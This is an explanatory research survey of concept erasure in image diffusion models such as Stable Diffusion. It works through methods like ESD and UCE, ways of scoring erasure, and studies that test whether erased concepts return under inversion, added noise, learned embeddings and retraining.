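# Whether concepts erased from image generators return under reworded, negated, translated and blended prompts

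## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model, or how it samples images, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, called the target concept. The target can be an object such as a church, an animal such as a horse, a style such as Van Gogh's, a person's face or a whole category of content. Some researchers call this unlearning or concept removal. The unedited model is the model before the change, and it serves as the baseline in tests. The erased model is the model after the change, whether or not the erasure worked.

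A typical method starts from the target concept's name and adjusts the model until prompts containing that name no longer produce images of the concept. The model may have lost the information needed to produce those images, or only the link between that information and the name.

Copyright was an early motive for erasing concepts. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image model with publicly downloadable weights, found that a prompt naming an artist would imitate that artist's style, and in January 2023 several artists sued the model's makers. Developers also want to stop models from imitating the likeness of real people and from producing sexual or violent images. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 concepts drawn from celebrities, artists' styles, protected characters such as Mickey Mouse, and unsafe content. A company that runs a model on its own servers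 can filter the prompts and the finished images. Once the weights are public, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues point out in *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a user can run the model at home without the filter. Retraining on a cleaned dataset avoids that weakness but takes a great deal of computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours and, in a test by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), still produced about half as many explicit images as version 1.4. Editing the weights takes much less computation than retraining, and the edit remains when the file is copied.

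### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out this design.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, so prompts about similar things tend to get similar vectors. The rest of the model receives the prompt only as these vectors, called $c$ here.

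The picture itself starts as random noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image, the latent $z$. At each step $t$ the denoising network estimates the noise in the current latent, the sampler removes part of it, and the network runs again on the result. After some tens of rounds the decoder expands the clean latent into pixels. The network acquires this ability in training, where engineers add known noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of captioned images and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of

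$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2 .$$

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity along a path between noise and image rather than predicting the noise itself. Zheng and colleagues treat noise prediction and flow matching as one process, in which a sampler repeatedly applies a learned update to its current state.

Cross-attention is the set of layers through which regions of the image draw on the words of the prompt. Each layer computes

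$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c,$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's working representation of the image and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each image region produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The match between a region's query and a token's key sets how strongly the token affects that region, and the value is what the region then takes in. For "a horse beside a church", the regions where the horse is forming should put most of their weight on the token "horse". According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion has such layers at four resolutions of the latent, from 64 down to 8.

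The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ only transform prompt vectors, so they are an obvious place to interfere with a name. But a concept can also be stored elsewhere in the network, including the self-attention layers, where image regions draw on one another. Gandikota and colleagues published heat maps in which these layers contribute car features whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

One more device makes the image follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning input, by dropping that input at random. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

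$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr).$$

The bracket is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. With $\alpha = 0$ the sampler ignores the prompt, and with $\alpha = 1$ it uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Values above 1 move the result past that prediction, further from the one without a prompt. This improves the match between text and image but reduces variety, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, equal to $\alpha - 1$. Suppose that in one coordinate the network predicts 2 without the prompt and 3 with it. At $\alpha = 7.5$, a setting that Gandikota and colleagues used in their image-quality tests, the guided value is $2 + 7.5 \times 1 = 9.5$. A negative prompt, a separate input that steers sampling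 away from its content, uses similar arithmetic.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

An editor can change the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices, the other layers of the denoising network, or the guidance formula. Two methods from 2023 shaped much of the later work. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota and colleagues, reverses the guidance formula and trains the model's weights to reproduce the result.

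Their starting point is the distribution of images that the new model ought to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the unedited weights, $x$ for an image and $c$ for the target concept. The better an image fits the label "Van Gogh", the less often the new model should produce it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then its gradient with respect to the image gives

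$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr).$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is such a gradient, up to a factor that depends on the noise level. Each term therefore has a counterpart that the network can compute, and the training target becomes

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\bigr).$$

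The procedure needs no training images. The model being edited partly denoises a latent using the prompt "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once without, and the training target is computed from these two predictions. Training uses a squared-error loss to move the edited model's prediction for the name toward that target. The edit takes a thousand of these updates.

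In the one-coordinate example, with $\eta = 1$, the target is $2 - (3 - 2) = 1$. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 2, guidance at $\alpha = 7.5$ now gives $2 + 7.5 \times (1 - 2) = -5.5$, where it used to give 9.5. Prompting with the name now steers the image away from what it names. But the loss includes only that prompt, so the prediction for a prompt that describes thick swirls of blue and yellow paint changes only to the extent that it depends on the same altered weights.

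How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the editor trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from images whose prompts contained his name and barely changed other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles and ESD-u for concepts that should disappear regardless of the prompt. A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage to other content. In models edited against explicit images, classification accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 7% at $\eta = 1$ and by 34% at $\eta = 10$.

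The method worked well for named styles. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, imitations by the unedited model 3.21, and images from ESD-x 1.12. The generated images all came from direct prompts, which name the target concept (for example, "Art by" followed by the artist's name). The study did not include indirect prompts, which describe or imply the concept without naming it. Objects were harder to erase, even when the prompt named them. After an attempt to erase churches, the model often still drew the building but left out the crosses.

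*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) calls the ESD loss the main erasure term in many methods that fine-tune a model, and adapts it to newer generators by replacing noise with velocities. It adds that some fast models, such as FLUX Schnell, have guidance trained into their prediction for the prompt, so the subtraction in the target may no longer isolate what the concept contributes.

### Unified Concept Editing

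Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve directly for new versions of the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The editor draws up a set $E$ of prompt vectors to edit, each with a desired output $v_i^*$, and a set $P$ of vectors whose outputs should stay the same. The new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 .$$

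To erase an artist, $v_i^*$ can be the old output for a generic word such as "art", so that the artist's name now produces what "art" used to produce. To erase a broad category of content, $v_i^*$ can be the old output for an empty prompt.

This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to points, and it has an exact answer. Write the vectors in $E$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_E$, their desired outputs in the same order as the columns of $V^*$, and the vectors in $P$ as the columns of $C_P$. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ then gives

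$$W = \bigl(V^* C_E^T + W^{\text{old}} C_P C_P^T\bigr)\bigl(C_E C_E^T + C_P C_P^T\bigr)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the vectors in $E$ and $P$ together span the whole embedding space, and the vectors for a short list of names do not. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preserved vector along every coordinate axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this safeguard as a third term in the objective. The edit took about 0.1 minutes per concept on Moon and colleagues' hardware, compared with 106 minutes for ESD.

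A toy case in two dimensions makes the formula concrete. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every vector passes through unchanged. The target concept's name is $(1,0)$ and its output should become $(0,0)$. A second vector, $(0,1)$, should keep its output. In the first factor the name contributes nothing, because its desired output is zero, and the preserved vector contributes $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. The second factor is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0) + \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, which is the identity and its own inverse. So

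$$W = \mathrm{diag}(0,1).$$

The name now yields $(0,0)$, as the editor intended. A description that avoids the name and lies at $(0.6, 0.8)$ had an output of $(0.6, 0.8)$ before the edit and has an output of $(0, 0.8)$ after it. The edit has removed the part that the description shares with the name, leaving an output four fifths of the original length.

The editor could add the description to $E$, also with the target $(0,0)$. The formula then maps the description to $(0, 0.4)$ and the preserved vector to $(0, 0.68)$. This halves the description's remaining output but also removes about a third of the output that was meant to stay.

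This toy example illustrates that an edit can remove all of the output for a concept's name but only part of the output for a description of it. It doesn't measure a real model, where prompt vectors have hundreds of dimensions, a prompt has several tokens, and UCE changes keys and values in many layers. Whether a remaining output like $(0, 0.8)$ is enough to draw the concept depends on the rest of the model's computation. The example also omits the safeguard along the coordinate axes. With weight $\lambda$ on those terms, the matrix would be $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda/(1+\lambda), 1)$, and a trace of the name's own output would survive too.

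### Other methods and a common definition

MACE trains adapters, which are small modules attached to a network, for individual concepts and merges the adapters for up to 100 concepts into the model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as an extension of UCE. Adversarially trained edits, such as Receler and AdvUnlearn, build on ESD and add deliberately difficult prompts to the training, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). Interventions at sampling time, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, change the guidance but not the weights, so a user who has the weights can skip the intervention. Newer training methods mostly change which prompts or which intermediate images the loss covers.

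In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier methods share the principle of mapping the target concept to a fixed, generic substitute, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Zheng and colleagues require that, at every state the sampler visits, the prompt for the target concept lead to the same next step as a harmless prompt would.

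Both definitions are based on the model's output. A model can meet them for every prompt the editor tries and still hold latent knowledge, meaning information from which it can produce the concept. Surface erasure means only that the concept stops appearing for the prompts used in training or testing, whether or not latent knowledge remains.

### How researchers score an erasure

In most tests, researchers use the erased model to generate images from a fixed set of prompts, then run a detector on the images. The occurrence rate is the share of images in which the detector finds the target concept. Any appearance of the concept in an erased model's images is called leakage.

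In the original ESD test, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a" plus the class name, and scored them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Gandikota and colleagues' UCE paper repeated the comparison on the same ten classes. The first three columns of numbers below are occurrence rates in percent for five of those classes and the average across all ten. The last two divide each erased model's rate by the unedited model's.

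| Erased class | Unedited | ESD-u | UCE | Ratio, ESD-u | Ratio, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The cassette player shows why a rate means little without its baseline. The unedited model drew a recognisable one in fewer than one image in six, so there was little to remove. An erased model with an occurrence rate of 10% would have kept about a tenth of its French horns, but nearly two thirds of its cassette players. Relative leakage corrects for this:

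$$\text{relative leakage} = \frac{\text{occurrence rate of the erased model}}{\text{occurrence rate of the unedited model on the same prompts}} .$$

A value of 0 means that the concept never appears, and 1 means that the edit made no difference.

The edited and unedited models should be compared on the same prompts because how often the unedited model produces a concept depends on the wording. Moon and colleagues ran one unedited model on two collections of prompts about unsafe content and got rates of 0.339 and 0.647. The comparison matters even more for indirect prompts, since a description often fails to produce the concept even in an unedited model. Suppose a description of a horse yields a horse in 40% of images before the edit and 20% after. Judged by the 20% alone, the edit looks fairly successful, but the model still produces a horse half as often as it did before.

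Changing the concepts and prompts can also reverse a ranking of methods. UCE beat ESD-u on most objects in the table, but ESD did better than UCE when Moon and colleagues tested ten artists' styles with roughly 10,000 varied prompts each. ESD's rate was 0.098, compared with 0.363 for UCE and 0.638 for the unedited model, so the relative leakage was 0.15 for ESD and 0.57 for UCE.

A detector's misses and false alarms affect relative leakage differently. If a detector finds the concept in a share $s$ of the images that contain it and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of those that do not, a true rate of $p$ is measured as $sp + f(1-p)$. With no false alarms, $s$ cancels out of the ratio between the two models' rates, provided it is the same for both, so misses do not change relative leakage. False alarms do distort the ratio. With $s = 1$, $f = 0.05$ and a true baseline of 60%, a perfect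 erasure would still have a measured relative leakage of about 0.08. Differences of a few points near zero are therefore unreliable.

For styles and cartoon characters, Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures, and first showed it three reference images of the concept. On images with known answers, it was right 82.5% of the time for styles and 83.2% for characters. Those figures do not separate misses from false alarms. The lowest rate in their style results, 0.038 for Receler, suggests that false alarms were rare on those images, because frequent false alarms would have raised every measured rate above that.

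Another weakness of an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 is that it assigns each image a single best label, and the available labels include "monastery" and "bell cote" as well as "church". If an edit removes the cross from a church but leaves the walls, the top label can change to a similar class, and the test then records the church as absent.

A model that draws almost everything badly can also have a low occurrence rate. Researchers therefore measure collateral damage, the loss of the ability to draw concepts that the editor meant to keep. In the ten-class test, the classifier recognised the nine other objects in an average of 78.2% of the unedited model's images, 79.8% after UCE and 63.2% after ESD-u.

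## Is an erased concept removed from the model or only hidden?

A low occurrence rate doesn't show whether an erased model has lost its information about a concept or only the link from the concept's name. Researchers have therefore tried to bring erased concepts back by giving the model part of a picture, changing how it samples, retraining it for a few minutes, or leaving out the prompt. Prompts optimised by computer search also recover erased content from many models. Most of these tests bring the concept back, but several also supply information about it, which makes its return weaker evidence that the model had kept the concept.

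### Three standards of erasure

The weakest standard covers only a list of prompts. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write it as

$$p_\theta(x \in X \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C ,$$

where $X$ is the set of images that show the target concept and $C$ holds the prompts that the editor set out to block. In practice the zero means a rate too low to measure. This standard corresponds to surface erasure.

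A stricter standard extends the condition to every possible prompt, including descriptions, translations and wordings that nobody has tried.

The strictest standard concerns the information left in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a model that never generates the concept under any circumstances and keeps no residual knowledge of it. The natural comparison is a model trained from the start on the same data without any pictures of the concept. A model trained without pictures of churches, for example, could still produce something like a church, because it would have learnt towers, arched windows and stone walls, and a careful description might be enough to combine them. Strict removal therefore allows some church-like pictures, but a church must be no easier to get from the erased model than from the one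 trained without churches.

Tests of these standards can show that an erasure failed more easily than they can show that it succeeded. A single result in which churches appear at a rate clearly above the detector's false alarm rate is enough to show failure. If a tester generates 500 images from one prompt and finds no church, the true rate for that prompt is probably below 0.6%, because a rate of 0.6% would leave all 500 images without a church only about one time in twenty ($0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$). But this result gives no information about other prompts or about what the weights contain.

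If a model generates a church after the concept was erased, the result is evidence against removal only if the test did not itself provide information about what a church looks like. The word "church" doesn't provide that information, but a photograph of a church does, and so does training on such photographs.

### Two accounts of what an edit does

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of how an edit could make a concept disappear. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the way the prompt steers the model, and the knowledge stays where it was. In destruction-based removal, as Lu and colleagues put it in the published version, the edit reduces the unconditional likelihood of the concept, meaning its probability when there is no prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

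$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt. $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the image fits the prompt $c$, and classifier-free guidance amplifies it. If the erased concept is a church, avoidance distorts $p(c \mid x)$ for the concept's name, whereas removal lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of a church.

A coherent picture of something else doesn't show whether the erased concept was removed from the model or only hidden. Lu and colleagues point out that a model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters.

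ESD is meant to remove a concept, but its effect is closer to avoidance. Its derivation starts from lowering $p(x)$ for images of the concept, but its loss trains only the model's response to the concept's name, so $p(x)$ changes only as a side effect.

The accounts predict different substitutes for the missing concept. If the prompt still steers toward a church but churches have become improbable, the model should produce something similar, and roughly the same thing each time. If the edit has broken the steering, which is avoidance, the substitutes should vary. Lu and colleagues followed the outputs for each concept as the edits grew stronger. The substitutes were consistent under gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept, and under the task-vector method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model toward the concept and then subtracts the resulting change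 from the original weights. ESD gave more varied pictures. This pattern is only a hint, because avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too, as Lu and colleagues note.

### Unfinished pictures, extra noise and a classifier

Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by applying several probes to seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painters' styles as the concepts to erase. Besides the methods already mentioned, the seven included RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit to catch embeddings that still produce the concept, and STEREO, which trains the model against difficult prompts.

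Two of the probes give the model visual context. For inpainting, the researchers masked a square in the centre of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. A model that restores the missing part of a church may contain knowledge of churches, or it may only continue the walls and sky around the hole. A classifier found the concept in 77.7% of the pictures completed by the unedited model and in 62% to 69% of those completed by the erased models. These scores are also hard to interpret, because the classifier scored whole pictures, and the four fifths of each picture outside the hole came from the unedited model.

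A more useful measure is the CLIP similarity between the concept's name and the contents of the hole alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, and the edited models ranged from 26.9 for UCE to 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model scored 25.9. It filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, even though it had resisted searches for a prompt that would bring the style back.

In the other visual probe, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps, and the erased model finishes the picture. This shows how much of the concept an erased model can complete from a rough start.

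The noise-based probe gives the erased model its ordinary prompt, without a picture, and adds extra random noise after each denoising step so that the image can drift from the path set by the edit. If the edit only steers the model around churches, some of the drifting paths should still end in one, but extra noise should make little difference if the edit has made churches improbable on every path.

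The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the target concept. The last column gives its success on concepts the edit was meant to leave alone. When the unedited model finished its own pictures, the classifier found the concept in 78.0% of them.

| Method | Direct prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise, best of 24 | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
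| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE's erasure looks almost complete on direct prompts, but when the model is given a picture with ten steps already done, its relative leakage is 62.1/78.0, or 0.80. STEREO produced no target concepts from direct prompts but still completed them in about a fifth of the ten-step pictures.

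An unfinished picture of a church contains information about churches, so these returns could come from the picture rather than the model. The methods at the bottom of the table started from the same kind of unfinished picture and seldom completed it, which suggests that the picture alone isn't enough. But those methods also did worst on unrelated concepts, so general damage to the model may explain some of their failures.

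For the noise column, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which raises the rate even if the extra noise does nothing. If each image independently had a 1% chance of showing a church, at least one of 24 would show it about 21% of the time. The rates in this column can therefore be compared with one another but not with those in the direct-prompt column. Under two common samplers that add ordinary amounts of noise, the rates for UCE and the two versions of ESD were already between 13% and 21%, so some of the very low rates in the first column may depend on a deterministic sampler. But the probe adds only randomness and selection to the original prompt, so the returning churches must come from the weights. Of all these probes, it therefore gives the clearest support for avoidance in UCE and ESD.

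In one example, the noise-based probe brought back a church where two kinds of search over the text input had failed with the same prompt and random seed, so the failed searches didn't mean that the concept was gone. The preprint presents this as a case involving models such as gradient ascent and STEREO, while the later project page of Lu and colleagues says that it happens particularly with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The difference matters because gradient ascent and STEREO look most like removal in the table. A church from either would weaken that reading, whereas one from UCE or ESD would only confirm what the other probes suggest.

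The project page also describes a probe that uses classifier guidance. A small classifier, trained on partly noised latents, estimates at each step whether the current latent contains the target concept, such as a church, and the sampler shifts the latent to raise that estimate. The page reports traces of erased concepts even in models that had withstood other probes. But the classifier learnt from pictures what the concept looks like, and it influences the image at every step, so some of the church may come from the classifier. Measuring how much would require applying the same classifier to a model trained without churches.

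Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance rather than removal. The probes agree well enough to support this for UCE and ESD. STEREO and the task-vector method don't fit neatly into either category, because with each method the erased concept returns under some probes but not others.

### Replacing the words with a picture

People give image generators pictures as well as words, for instance to edit a photograph. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested whether erasure holds for such inputs. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, including horse, ship and airplane, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and measured how often each class still appeared using an object detector. With 150 direct prompts per class, the original model produced the target in 96.1% of images, compared with 26.5% for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler.

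Weng and colleagues then used learned embeddings, which are vectors fitted to a reference picture and used in the prompt in place of a word. The model's weights don't change. When they fitted the vectors on the erased models, the rates rose to 91.1% for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. Vectors fitted on the unedited model and then moved to the erased ones gave much lower rates of 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%.

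Developers invented learned embeddings for personalisation, where a model learns to draw a specific thing, such as a user's own dog, from a few pictures. A horse that returns this way may therefore come partly from the reference picture. A single vector is far too small to store a whole picture, so the network must supply much of the detail. But a model that had learnt donkeys, zebras and cows could supply much of a horse even if it no longer had the concept of one.

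The other picture-based input is an inverted image. Inversion runs a deterministic sampler backwards, from a picture to a starting noise that should reproduce it. Weng and colleagues inverted pictures of each class, then generated images from the resulting noise with an empty prompt. When they ran both steps on the erased model, which requires access to its weights (a white-box setting), the concept returned in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. Even when the prompt named the erased concept, the rate exceeded 50% for every method. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, had also found starting noises that produce high-quality images of erased concepts, and concluded that the information persists in the model.

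That conclusion doesn't follow from the return alone, as the sampler's arithmetic shows. A deterministic sampler computes each cleaner latent $z_{t-1}$ from the noisier one $z_t$ by

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta ,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. Take a useless network that always predicts zero. The formula shrinks to

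$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}\; z_t .$$

Each backward step divides the latent by a constant, and each forward step multiplies it by the same constant, so this network perfectly reproduces every picture of a horse despite having learnt nothing about horses.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a realistic version of this check on an untrained, randomly initialised network. Plain inversion reproduced Van Gogh's style in 48% of cases and a celebrity's face in 86%. The group's earlier method, *TINA* (2026), corrects the small errors that build up during inversion, and the group had presented its reconstructions as compelling evidence that visual knowledge survives erasure. On the untrained network, *TINA* reproduced the style in 60% of cases and the face in 88%.

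Weng and colleagues used plain inversion, so their rates above 90% can't by themselves show that the erased models retained any information about horses. In another experiment, they replaced the region of the latent where the target was forming with fresh noise partway through sampling. The rate for ESD fell from 92.9% to 35.1%, so the latent had evidently contained much of the information about the object.

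The inversion results still allow a comparison between models. Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures on the unedited model and moved the resulting noise to the erased models. That noise matches the unedited model's predictions, so it should reproduce the picture on another model only if that model behaves similarly without a prompt. The rate was 95.2% for UCE, 79.0% for Receler and 57.3% for ESD. UCE seems to have left the model's unprompted behaviour almost unchanged, as the avoidance account would predict, and ESD seems to have changed it more.

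### TINA+ and the untrained network

Xiang and colleagues redesigned their test so that an untrained network would fail it. The zero-predicting network suggests what to look for. Its "starting noise" is only a faint copy of the picture, whereas real noise has a large and predictable size. For a latent with $D$ numbers, adding noise in the normal way gives an expected squared length, which the researchers call its energy, of

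$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D .$$

As $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches 0, the expected energy approaches $D$. On the untrained network, the energy moved in the opposite direction and collapsed. TINA+ therefore penalises any backward path whose energy falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also skips the first tenth of the path, where the calculation is fragile, by adding ordinary noise directly to the picture. The prompt stays empty throughout, so the test doesn't depend on the link between words and pictures.

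With these changes, the untrained network produced neither the style nor the face in 50 attempts at each. The erased models still returned their concepts. Across eight erasure methods, the average success rate was 89.5% for church, 88.5% for parachute, 79.3% for garbage truck, 75.0% for tench (a kind of fish) and 66.8% for Van Gogh's style. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's type of network. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

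TINA+ has a better control than the other inversion tests, but it is still a weak one, because an untrained network can't denoise anything. Xiang and colleagues also designed the energy penalty after seeing this kind of network produce false positives, so the network's failure under the new rule is partly built in. A model trained on everything except churches would be a much harder control, because it would denoise competently and its latents would have normal energy. Starting from a noise computed from a picture of a church, it might reproduce the church well out of walls, windows and towers. Nobody knows whether its rate would be 10% or 85%, and the meaning of the 89.5% depends on that number.

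As further evidence, Xiang and colleagues recorded activations inside the ESD models for the starting noises of four erased objects, and the activations formed a separate cluster for each object. This shows that the network responds differently to noises derived from different kinds of picture. A competent network that had never seen a church might do the same, because pictures of churches differ from pictures of fish in many ways that can be detected without knowing what a church is.

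### Retraining an erased model

Fine-tuning tests how much further training an erased model needs before the concept returns. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned ESD and UCE models with ten objects or five painters' styles erased. They used DreamBooth, a personalisation method that ties a small set of reference pictures to a rare made-up word, and ESD training with the direction of guidance reversed. Both procedures recovered the cassette player in under seven minutes on a single graphics card.

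A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of images from the unedited model and 0.5% of images from the ESD models. DreamBooth raised the ESD figure to 47.0%, and reversed ESD training raised it to 76.7%. The UCE models started at 11.2% and reached 58.3% with DreamBooth and 48.8% with reversed ESD training.

Liu and Zhang infer that ESD and UCE only suppress concepts. By their formal criterion, a concept is not genuinely removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt can raise its probability above zero. But a model never trained on churches would also fail this criterion if it could learn to draw one in a few minutes.

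Some of the results suggest that DreamBooth did teach the models new material. CLIP similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.226 for the unedited model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. The last score is more than four times the unedited model's, so the increase can't simply be the return of something the edit had hidden. DreamBooth could also make a concept appear less often. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of the UCE model's images after the attempted erasure, but in only 15.0% after fine-tuning on pictures of golf balls.

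Reversed ESD training could be better evidence, because it doesn't need reference pictures. Its training target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, $c^*$ is a broader prompt such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Which model supplies these predictions makes all the difference. If it is the erased model, the church comes back out of information in its own weights, and that would be strong evidence of latent knowledge. If it is the unedited model, the procedure copies the church in from outside.

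The paper's wording suggests that the bracket is computed with the erased model, but its notation is ambiguous, and for ESD the arithmetic suggests the unedited model. In the earlier one-coordinate example, an ESD model predicts 1 for the concept's name and 2 without a prompt, so its bracket is $1 - 2 = -1$. This points away from the concept, so training on it should deepen the erasure. The unedited model's bracket is $3 - 2 = 1$, which points toward the concept. The rates after retraining are also close to the unedited model's, at 74.5% against 77.0% for church and 100% against 99.8% for French horn, as would be expected if retraining copied the unedited model.

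Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, compared more erasure methods and measured how far each model came back. Starting from a few pictures of the erased concept, they inverted them on the erased model, blended the resulting latents to create more training pictures, and trained a small adapter for about 15 minutes. Their recovery score is

$$\frac{\text{rate after retraining} - \text{rate of the erased model}}{\text{rate of the unedited model} - \text{rate of the erased model}} .$$

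A score of 0% means that the retraining restored nothing, and 100% means that it restored the unedited model's rate.

The scores varied widely between methods. For parachutes, Forget-Me-Not, which weakens attention to the concept, scored 91.7%, and ESD scored 80.9%. AdvUnlearn scored 4.1%, and Scissorhands, which alters the weights most sensitive to the concept, scored 0%. Polowczyk and colleagues call erasure that is easy to reverse short-term forgetting, and erasure that is hard to reverse long-term forgetting. They think the methods that produce long-term forgetting have replaced the knowledge, while methods like ESD have only broken the connection between the prompt and the picture.

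For churches, the table compares these scores with the TINA+ results for the same erasure methods. SPM inserts small modules that block the concept's features, SalUn alters the weights it identifies as important to the concept, and EraseDiff balances forgetting against the model's other abilities during training.

| Method | Churches returned by TINA+ (%) | Recovery score after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
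| Forget-Me-Not | 92 | 75 |
| SPM | 90 | 75 |
| ESD | 90 | 72 |
| SalUn | 90 | 62 |
| EraseDiff | 94 | 51 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92 | 18 |
| Scissorhands | 90 | 2 |

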